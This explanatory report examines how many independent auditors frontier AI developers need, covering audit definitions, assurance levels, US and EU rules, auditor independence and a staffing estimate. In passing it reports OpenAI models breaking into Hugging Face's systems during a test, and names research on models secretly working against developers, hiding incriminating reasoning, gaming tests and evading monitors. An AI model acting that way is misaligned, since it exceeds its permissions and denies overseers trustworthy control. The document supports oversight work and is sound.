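# How Many Auditors Frontier AI Needs: Capacity, Concentration and Single Points of Failure

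## What a frontier AI audit is and who must have one

A frontier AI audit is an independent check of how safely and securely a company builds and runs the most capable AI models. The organisation that performs the audit, called the auditor, sees information that the company keeps from the public. A frontier developer is a company that builds models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Illinois has made yearly audits compulsory from 2028, and other legislatures are considering heavier duties. Few organisations can do this work, and the best known of them are small. Whether there are enough auditors depends first on what counts as an audit, because a three-week test of one model needs far fewer people than an ongoing inspection of a whole company.

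In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define a frontier AI audit as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Verification means confirming whether a particular claim is true, such as how much computing power went into training a model. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Both require deep access to non-public information, and an assessment without that access doesn't count as an audit. The audit covers misuse by criminals or states, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

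### Audits and their relatives

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it can write working code for a cyberattack. Red-teaming is more open-ended. Testers look for ways to make the system misbehave, much as hired outsiders try to break into a company's computer network. An audit normally uses both, but neither can establish how the company as a whole behaves. Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of assuming otherwise an "abstraction error". A tester might show that a developer's flagship product is well controlled while an internal research model with wider permissions goes unexamined, or might test a model behind a strict filter that the company relaxes a month later. In either case, a correct test result would lead to a wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine computing hardware and governance (who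 decides on a release, and under what pressure) as well as the models.

Government testing before release is similar to an audit in some ways. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested unreleased models, sometimes with access to internal documents, and developers fixed problems that these bodies found. But the testing focuses on a model that is about to be released and does not cover most of the company. Government bodies could also do audits, according to Brundage and colleagues, who nonetheless argue against relying mainly on them because governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and because this would concentrate a great deal of power over AI.

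Many companies also have an internal audit department that is partly independent of the teams that make the products. Its staff may see more than any outsider will, but Brundage and colleagues place them below the threshold of independence because they work for the company they are checking.

Outside the specialist literature, people often use these words interchangeably. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) described mandatory audits as work for "AI evaluators", and Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) grouped assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying as closely related forms of one activity. This distorts a count of auditors, because an organisation that runs excellent capability evaluations may have no one who can review a company's decision records or its network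 security.

METR, a nonprofit research group that measures what AI models can do, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude while it was still part of the Alignment Research Center. Some people took this work for an audit, and in 2024 METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" either model. The tests were informal pilots or research collaborations. Under its non-disclosure agreements, METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell outsiders what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would affect a decision to release. Its access was also too limited for an audit. OpenAI acknowledged in its account of GPT-4 that the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the final version. METR added that its top priority was the science of evaluation, that it did not need to be an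 auditor to succeed at this, and that it would be happy to see others enter the field.

That was the position in 2024. METR has since gone beyond measuring models to checking a developer's claims, by reviewing Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first frontier AI audits, at the lowest of their levels. The label needs some caution because three of them work at METR, and they write elsewhere in the same paper that frontier AI auditing in its full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025. They also acknowledge that work at the lowest level would not qualify as an audit under some other professions' standards.

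### Four depths of audit

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much the auditor still has to take on trust.

- At AAL-1, limited assurance, the auditor spends some weeks testing several versions of one system through its programming interface, with safety filters on and off, and reads a small amount of internal material. It can find dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out and glaring gaps between policies and documentation, but it will miss capabilities that only sophisticated probing reveals, practices that differ from the paperwork, and anything the company hides on purpose.
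- At AAL-2, moderate assurance, the auditor has months, partial access to the workings of the models, samples of training logs, records of decisions, and interviews with staff in several departments. It can find negligence, cherry-picked test results and broken rules in the areas it samples, but not problems outside the sample, secret training runs or sophisticated fraud.
- At AAL-3, high assurance, the auditor stays for years with full access to every model and to the training data, and may examine any system, process or decision. It can find most concealment, including major training runs that the company did not disclose, but not a deception that corrupts the monitoring tools themselves or begins in the hardware supply chain.
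- At AAL-4, very high assurance, auditors watch continuously, using tamper-evident logs, physical tests of hardware and unannounced inspections. They can find deliberate deception down to fairly small hidden training runs, but not entirely new methods of evasion or unknown flaws in long-trusted cryptography.

When the paper appeared, only AAL-1 was ready for use. The paper projected that AAL-2 would become workable by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it, and described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible for now. It recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the frontier.

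The levels also differ in who must do the work, which directly affects the size of the auditor pool. One organisation or a small team can carry out an AAL-1 audit. AAL-2 requires an accredited organisation, probably with subcontractors for subjects such as biosafety, and a lead auditor responsible for the whole audit. AAL-3 requires several accredited auditors on engagements lasting many years, paid by someone other than the developer. AAL-4 requires multiple teams, selected separately, with no shared dependencies. Five organisations that all used the same testing software might handle a round of AAL-1 audits well but still be unable to staff one AAL-4 audit between them.

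### What the law requires in December 2026

Illinois is the only US state that requires frontier AI audits by law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

New York nearly became the first state to require frontier AI audits. Its RAISE Act included yearly independent audits when the governor signed it, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, though it was then unclear whether the amendments already agreed would keep them. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that those amendments brought the act closer to California's SB 53. California's legislators had deliberately left audits out of that law. By July, neither state required audits, according to Davis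 Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The most demanding text is still a proposal. In July the Massachusetts Senate attached AI rules to an economic development package, including the audit terms in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026). The House had passed its own version by 148 votes to 2, without any frontier AI provisions. Negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since 30 July and were still deadlocked on 3 December, according to Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026). The bill dies unless both chambers pass a common text by 5 January 2027.

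U.S. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits, according to *What They're Saying* from Trahan's office. They also released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Nobody had formally introduced that draft as of December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

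| Measure | Who | Duty and interval | Standard | Start | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million | Compliance audit every year | The Act's rules on safety frameworks and reporting | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if later | Law |
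| Massachusetts, Senate text | Large frontier developers | Compliance audit every year, plus a risk evaluation at least every 120 days | The bill's framework and reporting rules for the audit; each category of catastrophic risk for the evaluation | 1 January 2027, or 180 days after a developer first qualifies, if later | In talks between the chambers |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | The largest developers | Independent third-party audits | A tiered federal framework based on risk | None yet | Bill in Congress |
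| Great American AI Act (federal) | Developers of AI models | A federal framework, with state laws on model development suspended for three years | The federal framework | None yet | Discussion draft |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No audit, since the amendments removed the clause | None | Other duties start on 1 January 2027 | Law without audits |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it and offer general-purpose models with systemic risk | External evaluation of each such model, with exceptions | The Code's own terms for evaluating systemic risk | In use since August 2025 | Voluntary |

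The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks. In practice, that means checking whether the company wrote, published and followed its own plan for managing catastrophic risk, and whether it made the required reports on new models. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, and a named lead auditor signs the result. The audit clause does not require anyone to test a model. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, which includes experience employing or contracting with people who know frontier model safety. A large accounting or law firm with a few specialists on contract could plausibly meet that wording, so many more firms may qualify to audit for Illinois than could do an AAL-2 audit.

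The same clause requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards. Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI, so the clause currently refers to standards that hardly exist in this field. The auditor and developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, but the developer may pay the auditor if the payment does not depend on the findings. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that a developer that fails to have the audit done risks a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. The audit clause makes no exception for a developer that tried and failed to find an auditor.

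The Massachusetts text would require much more work from the pool of auditors. Besides the yearly compliance audit, each large developer would need at least three risk evaluations a year. The evaluators would have access to the developer's most capable models. They would independently assess each type of catastrophic risk, examine how far the models can automate AI research, and state publicly where they disagree with the developer's latest risk report. A developer could divide this work among several evaluators, as long as together they cover all of it. The independence rule is also stricter than in Illinois. It forbids financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and an evaluator must certify its independence to the attorney general before taking the job. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that the proposal had split the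 industry.

CCIA and SIIA (2026), two trade associations for technology companies, objected that there is no credible or standardised ecosystem for such audits, and no recognised certification, licensing or oversight of auditors. They have an obvious interest in lighter rules, but Brundage and colleagues, who want more audits, agree that standards are lacking. The Senate text partly addresses this by having the attorney general publish qualification standards, explore a licensing system, and support new organisations that want to become evaluators. But the attorney general would have a year to draw up this plan, while audits for developers that already qualify could fall due almost as soon as the bill became law.

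Federal action could raise or lower this demand. The Great American AI Act draft would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years after enactment. If Congress passed it in 2027, the Illinois audits might not begin in 2028, although a court might have to decide whether the override covers audit requirements. Illinois allows a developer to comply with a federal standard instead of the state one only if the federal standard includes audits at least as strict as its own. The FRONTIER Act might require such audits, but its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January. California may also add to the demand. On 7 December, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reported on the Assure Act, a new bill that would put outside auditors inside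 the large developers.

The EU's AI Act places no general duty on developers of general-purpose models to have an external audit. The external checks come from the Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the act. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, which is less than an audit of the company. They may skip this evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not appoint one. In the second case, they must treat the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when they judge whether the risk is acceptable. Neither Illinois nor the Massachusetts Senate has a comparable exception in its audit terms. A shortage of evaluators would therefore lead to skipped evaluations in Europe,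 whereas in Illinois it would more likely lead to fines or to audits by whoever was available.

### The claim about the size of the pool

Brundage and colleagues hold that a mature system needs "a sufficiently large and diverse pool of qualified auditors" rather than a small set that does the work repeatedly. They expect a broad pool to bring in the necessary range of expertise, reward innovation, keep several methods in use and make a single point of failure less likely. A single point of failure here is an auditor whose loss would stop audits that nobody else could take over in time. These expectations are reasonable, but they state them in one sentence and offer no evidence for them there. Several of them also work for organisations that already assess frontier models and would gain from a larger market.

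The paper gives no figure for "sufficiently large". A footnote lists what it depends on: the number of clients, how many audits they need, how broad and deep each audit is, and how many qualified people can do the work. It also advises policymakers to monitor capacity when they introduce audit duties. Illinois has not clearly given anyone that job. The state's emergency management agency must report every year on safety incidents and other developments relevant to the Act, but the listed items don't include a count of available auditors. The number of audits needed can also rise without any new developers. Massachusetts would take a developer from the one engagement a year that Illinois requires to at least four.

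## Who counts as an available auditor

Many firms might meet the Illinois wording on competence, but a developer that needed an audit next spring would find far fewer that could do it. To be available, an auditor must have the skills for that particular audit, be independent of the developer and keep the developer's secrets safe. It must also get access to the evidence, accept the legal risk and have enough people free at the right time.

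### The six filters

Brundage and colleagues say an auditor needs, at minimum, deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, plus specialists in subjects such as biological or nuclear weapons. Subcontractors can provide some of this expertise.

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants more than that. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an audit team's expertise must match the development team's role for role. If nobody on the audit team knows how to do a particular job, he argues, nobody can audit the people who do it. An auditor would then need people who understand how to assemble training data, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results), the monitoring software, and every other job at the company. This makes some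 sense, because a reviewer who has never run a large training job may not know which logs to ask for. The rule is probably too strict for the Illinois compliance audit. It is closer to right for an AAL-2 audit, and it means that an audit team has a minimum size, which depends on how many kinds of job the developer has and hardly at all on how many people do each one.

Skill is also hard to certify. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in her own name, doubts that the field is ready to "verify" or "audit" much. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may have taught models to do well on the existing tests. An examiner could check that a candidate knows how to review a company's network security, but nobody could yet write an equally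 reliable exam on how to detect a model that hides its intentions.

The same person can pass the independence filter for one developer and fail it for another. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have no direct financial stake in the company they assess, and audit firms to keep auditing strictly separate from consulting. Payment shouldn't depend on the findings, and no single client should provide much of an auditor's income.

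A developer must also be able to trust the auditor with material that competitors and foreign governments would like to steal. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that it considered near-misses. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them paid use of public AI models. In May, attackers probed METR's public-facing systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information in either case, and has since invested more in security. In *METR DFIR Role*, a hostile account, Ottenheimer (2026) puts the loss from the stolen key at roughly $600,000 in credits and says the theft went unnoticed for three weeks.

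Some people fail this filter for reasons they can't control. Brundage and colleagues mention that export controls may stop foreign nationals from seeing certain information, and that developers may worry about secrets leaking between companies that share an auditor. They suggest that auditors use monitored company devices or work on the developer's premises. Either measure would make it easier for a small organisation to pass, but the auditor would then depend on its client for equipment or workspace.

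Access is largely up to the developer. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed in November to spend six weeks inside OpenAI reviewing the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour in its models. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier promised outside researchers "employee level" access. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised.

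An auditor's availability also depends on the kind of access it has. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. If he is right, a skilled auditor that receives a large archive but no interviews is only nominally available.

Liability could deter auditors from examining the riskiest systems, where they are most useful. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors usually have much less money than developers or insurers, while a single finding could move the share price of a very large company. An auditor might therefore decline the work for fear that the company would dispute an honest result and sue. The paper presents this as a possibility, and it is unclear whether auditors have already turned down work for this reason.

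Auditors' staff availability changes from month to month, so an organisation that passes every other filter in January may have nobody to send in March.

### Three ways of counting

Suppose five auditors pass the first five filters for at least some developers. One has 40 audit staff and the others have 10 each. The supply can be counted as five auditors or as 80 staff, half of whom work for the largest auditor.

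Now suppose two of the small auditors are busy, and the director of the large one used to run safety at Developer A. Developer A can choose from two auditors with 20 staff in total. Developer B, which has no tie to the large auditor, can choose from three with 60 staff in total. These are the developers' choice sets, and both differ from the overall counts of organisations and staff.

The choice sets can't be added together either, because the same 20 people appear in both. If Developer B hires both available small auditors in the same month, Developer A has nobody left. An official who counted five organisations, or who asked each developer separately whether it could find an auditor, would miss this problem.

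A count of staff can also mislead if it ignores their skills. Eighty people who all test model behaviour cannot review a company's board minutes or inspect its data centres. Under Chiodo's rule, hiring 20 more behaviour testers wouldn't make those parts of the audit possible.

### Who is available now

METR had 35 staff in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Business Insider. That figure covers the whole team, so presumably fewer people could work on an audit. METR has since hired more people, at least one of them from Anthropic.

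In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that they had company equipment, workspace and internal tools. METR had 35 staff in August, so the team was about a sixth of the organization. If five developers each took a team of six, METR would have five people left for its research, its management and every other request.

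Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic was in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four outside organisations that will work inside the company:

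- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) puts the team at six people for four months.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. The two organisations also plan a separate assessment of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.
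- Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as their developers intend. Its six weeks begin in early December, and it has not announced how many people it will send.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training, a field known as interpretability. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

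Together the two developers have named six organisations, and METR appears on both lists. Fewer than six could audit either company. OpenAI's four assessors each have a narrow technical assignment, and none is assigned to review the company's governance or network security.

Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought it looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Even so, an organisation that helps to debug a training run would be a poor choice to certify the result, though the same people might count as independent at Google DeepMind.

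The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation employ people with many of the same skills. But a developer facing the Illinois deadline couldn't simply hire either institution, because both are government bodies with their own testing programmes. A total that included their staff would measure how much expertise exists rather than how much is for hire.

### Why METR struggles to hire

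Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher who founded METR, said in August that it could raise the money it needed, but that a shortage of people limited its growth. She would ideally like it to be many times larger. Neev Parikh, a researcher at METR, said the shortage already restricted which questions the team could study, and that he would be very happy to see the whole field grow tenfold.

High pay has not solved the problem. 金融界 put the top advertised salary in August at $503,000. METR's undated listing for *Member of Technical Staff, Research* offered $250,000 to $450,000, and possibly much more for exceptional researchers. According to Ottenheimer, METR advertised for a specialist in investigating cyberattacks around the start of September, at $402,048 to $578,583. Because these are different jobs, the figures don't show how fast pay has risen, but they are consistent with METR's careers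 page, which describes base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs".

METR cannot match the equity (company shares) that developers offer. An engineer at a successful developer may own shares worth far more than a year's salary. Equity shrinks the pool of auditors by giving people a reason to stay at the developers and by creating a conflict of interest for those who leave and keep their shares. METR's president, Chris Painter, expects that more company staff would join if the industry had clear rules. He thinks the field could then expand very quickly, but nobody can test that until a demanding law is in force.

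The shortage extends beyond METR. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, concluded that there are not enough people with the right skills for a regime like the one proposed in Massachusetts. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas whose courses teach some of these skills, told her that very few people can answer both the technical questions and the related ones about how a company governs itself. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, called ongoing auditing "a really intensive ask" but did not think the challenge was insurmountable.

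### What accounting and security firms can add

Large professional firms have many more people who already know how to audit. They can trace a claim back to a document, test whether a company follows its own procedures and record their work so that someone else can check it. Most evaluators of AI models have had less practice at this.

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and sells AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) says that technical evaluators understand model behaviour, new capabilities and methods of attack, while assurance professionals understand governance, internal controls and evidence. She says neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. Her firm would benefit from rules that favoured accredited assessors, but she applies this limit to her own profession as much as to technical evaluators.

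Some firms are trying to combine the two. The American accountants' professional body and AIUC, which certifies AI agents, now offer a joint product that pairs the accountants' standard examination of a company's data controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, also evaluates AI systems for clients. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained that many existing evaluations look only at performance and neglect issues such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities.

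Experience with businesses that use AI doesn't show that a firm can examine a company training a frontier model. A large firm could plausibly work with specialist evaluators as subcontractors or in a consortium, as Brundage and colleagues also suggest. This would make good use of the accountants' skills. But if five accounting firms all planned to subcontract the technical work to METR, they would add very little to the number of frontier AI audits that could happen at once.

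### The dispute over independence

In September, Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. Critics had also singled out evaluators, including individuals at METR, for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good and has long treated advanced AI as a grave danger. One example involved the investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former official who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

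METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. According to 金融界, METR also refuses money from the developers' employees but accepts computing power. Ottenheimer objects to that exception. He says the Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 in credits donated by OpenAI and took place on OpenAI's premises.

The two complaints imply opposite biases. Friends and former colleagues at a developer might make an evaluator too lenient, while a prior belief that AI is very dangerous might make the same evaluator too harsh. METR's reply deals with money and dates, which neither complaint is mainly about. The people complaining also have their own interests, since the executives run companies that the evaluators would examine and the White House prefers the industry to police itself.

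The blogger SE Gyges makes the more detailed case on social ties in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). The post quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. If the same standard applied here, Gyges argues, METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, which outsiders might not otherwise know about, but disclosure doesn't remove their influence.

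Placing auditors inside a company could create new ties. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko this arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo worried that auditors who get a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks would find it harder to criticise people who had almost become their friends. An auditor that passes the independence filter at first could therefore fail it later.

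AI companies and safety officials respond in Curi's report that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the developers are well suited to evaluating models. METR's history supports them. A two-year ban on auditing a former employer would have kept Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022, out of the GPT-4 tests that helped to establish the field.

Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise with the strictest rules for lead auditors. A lead auditor should hold no direct equity in the audited company and should disclose indirect conflicts. Everyone else on the team may hold equity but must disclose it. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, someone who recently left a developer could join as a subcontractor with a very specific technical task. The auditor should justify any such departure from normal practice and disclose it prominently.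 A public register of affiliations and financial stakes would let outsiders check them.

This seems a reasonable way to keep scarce experts in use, but the paper acknowledges that a lead auditor with no conflicts could act as a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. It proposes making lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. A signature is less reassuring when the signer cannot judge the technical work, and this will happen more often when fewer experts are free of ties to developers.

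### Four hard cases

Under this compromise, an engineer who still owns Anthropic shares could not lead an audit of Anthropic, but could serve on the team after disclosing them. Selling the shares would be cleaner, but Brundage and colleagues point out that former employees of private companies often can't sell at short notice. If the engineer audited OpenAI instead, a damaging report might increase the value of their Anthropic shares. The proposed ban covers only equity in the company under audit, so this conflict would have to be handled through disclosure. Shares held through an index fund create a milder conflict, and Brundage and colleagues leave the exact rules for them to later work.

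A researcher who left a developer last month may be the best available guide to how its systems work. As a compromise, the researcher could do a limited job, such as explaining how to read the training logs, under a lead auditor who made the judgements. It would be sensible to keep the researcher away from anything he or she had built. For audits of this developer, such a person counts as an additional specialist but not an additional lead auditor. OpenAI's rules for its embedded assessors also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

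A security firm with no expertise in alignment counts as an available specialist. It can test whether an outsider could steal a model. This test is an essential part of a full audit, and there is an established supply of people qualified to do it. The firm shouldn't lead an AAL-2 audit unless it brings in people who understand model behaviour.

The hardest case is an evaluator that isn't allowed to publish what it finds. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI prevents it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI may also ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from the rest of the report. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research can't publish information from its conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

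Anthropic has used a similar power. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could speed up other developers. METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

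Confidentiality alone shouldn't disqualify an auditor. Brundage and colleagues expect the public to see only a redacted or summarised report. It matters more whether someone other than the managers under review gets the full findings, and whether the auditor may say publicly that something is missing. Transluce meets both conditions, since its unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and it may say if the restrictions affected its conclusions. METR's early tests of GPT-4 would not have met the second condition. Even so, the public will learn nothing about OpenAI's internal-only models from Transluce's report, and outsiders have no other way to examine those models.

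## How many auditors the work requires

Whether the existing organisations are too small depends on how much auditing there is to do. The yearly demand is the number of developers, times the audits each one needs per year, times the person-weeks per audit (a person-week is one person working for one week). Audit staff spend only part of their working time on audits. Dividing the demand by the weeks one person spends on audits each year gives the smallest staff that could keep up if all their audit time were filled. Work piles up when auditors have no spare time, so this number should then be divided by a target utilisation, the share of available audit time that the auditors plan to fill.

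> Staff needed = (developers × audits per developer per year × person-weeks per audit) ÷ (working weeks per person × share of time spent on audits × target utilisation)

The last two terms are easy to confuse. An auditor who works 44 weeks a year and can spend 60% of them on audits has 26.4 weeks available. At a target utilisation of 80%, the auditor books about 21 of those weeks and keeps about five free for unexpected work. The other 40% of the working year is unavailable for audits because it goes to research, building tests, hiring and training.

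The 60% is an assumption. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes some of the work that fills the rest of the time. Besides assessing developers, METR released its evaluation software for others to use, studied how AI speeds up software engineering, and hired researchers and operations staff. The report doesn't break down hours, but 60% looks high for an organisation that puts research first. An accounting firm might spend a larger share of its time on assessments, at least until its tests went out of date.

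### How much labour one audit takes

Nobody seems to have published how many hours a frontier AI audit took. The best substitute is a set of prices from Brundage and colleagues, who call them loose estimates with very high uncertainty. Dividing these prices by the cost of a person-week gives an estimate of the labour involved. A person-week costs about $11,400 if a person costs $500,000 a year, including overheads, and works 44 weeks.

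| Level | Duration | Estimated price | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | 26–53 |
| AAL-2 | Months, at least | $1 million or more | 88 or more |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Several years, or continuous | Several million dollars a year | 264 a year at $3 million, 440 at $5 million |

An AAL-2 audit would then occupy eight people for 11 weeks. An AAL-3 audit costing $3 million a year would occupy six people full time.

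The conversion could be wrong in either direction. METR has advertised research salaries of up to $450,000 before overheads, so $500,000 a person may be too low for senior technical staff. At $750,000 a person, $1 million buys only 59 person-weeks. Some of the price also covers computing rather than staff time. But $1 million is the bottom of the AAL-2 estimate, and an audit of a company with dozens of models could easily cost twice that.

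METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports offer a partial check. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says a small team started on 20 August 2025 and finished ten weeks later, on 28 October. The next such review took three weeks. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says work began on 11 February, a draft went to Anthropic two weeks later, and the final versions went for publication review on 4 March. If "a small team" means four people working full-time, the first review took 40 person-weeks and the second took 12. The true figures were probably lower, since reviewers spend part of such a period waiting for answers.

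These were mostly document reviews, and an AAL-2 audit would involve much more. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about how it had trained its models, then tried to check the answers by interviewing employees, but managed to interview only one. An AAL-2 audit requires interviews across the safety, security, policy and product teams, and repeating some of the company's own tests.

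Extra rounds of questions can be worth the time. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on its models' written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it might teach a model to hide incriminating thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Reviewers with no time for follow-up questions would probably have accepted the first answer.

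### An illustrative example with eight developers

Suppose each of eight developers needs one AAL-2 audit a year, which takes 88 person-weeks, and three risk evaluations, which take 40 person-weeks each. This roughly matches the Massachusetts Senate's proposal. The 40 person-weeks is an assumption, near the middle of the AAL-1 range.

1. Each developer needs 88 + (3 × 40) = 208 person-weeks a year.
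2. Eight developers need 8 × 208 = 1,664 person-weeks.
3. Each member of staff supplies 44 × 0.6 = 26.4 person-weeks.
4. The minimum staff is 1,664 ÷ 26.4 = 63 people.
5. At 80% utilisation, the staff needed is 63 ÷ 0.8 = 79 people.

The work requires about ten audit staff for every developer. The annual audits alone would need 33 staff in total, which is close to METR's entire staff in August.

The Illinois law would need even fewer auditors. Its compliance audit doesn't require anyone to test a model, so the labour may be closer to that of an AAL-1 engagement. At 40 person-weeks each, eight audits would take about 15 people, many of whom could come from accounting or law firms. On these assumptions, the Illinois law, the only audit law enacted so far, creates a modest amount of work, and a law on the Massachusetts pattern would create about five times as much.

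Anthropic has already had more than four engagements a year. Besides the two sabotage reviews, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR also included Anthropic in a joint assessment of four developers, sent a researcher to attack its internal monitoring, and assessed its AI-driven research in October. These six engagements took place between August 2025 and October 2026, and most were much lighter than an AAL-2 audit.

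### What changes the answer most

Each row below changes one input and leaves the rest of the example alone.

| Change | Person-weeks a year | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,664 | 79 |
| Five developers | 1,040 | 49 |
| Twelve developers | 2,496 | 118 |
| Annual audit takes 176 person-weeks ($2 million) | 2,368 | 112 |
| A person-year costs $750,000, so the annual audit takes 59 | 1,429 | 68 |
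| Each risk evaluation takes 20 person-weeks | 1,184 | 56 |
| Each risk evaluation takes 80 person-weeks | 2,624 | 124 |
| Staff spend 40% of their time on audits | 1,664 | 118 |
| Staff spend 80% of their time on audits | 1,664 | 59 |
| Target utilisation of 70% | 1,664 | 90 |
| Target utilisation of 90% | 1,664 | 70 |

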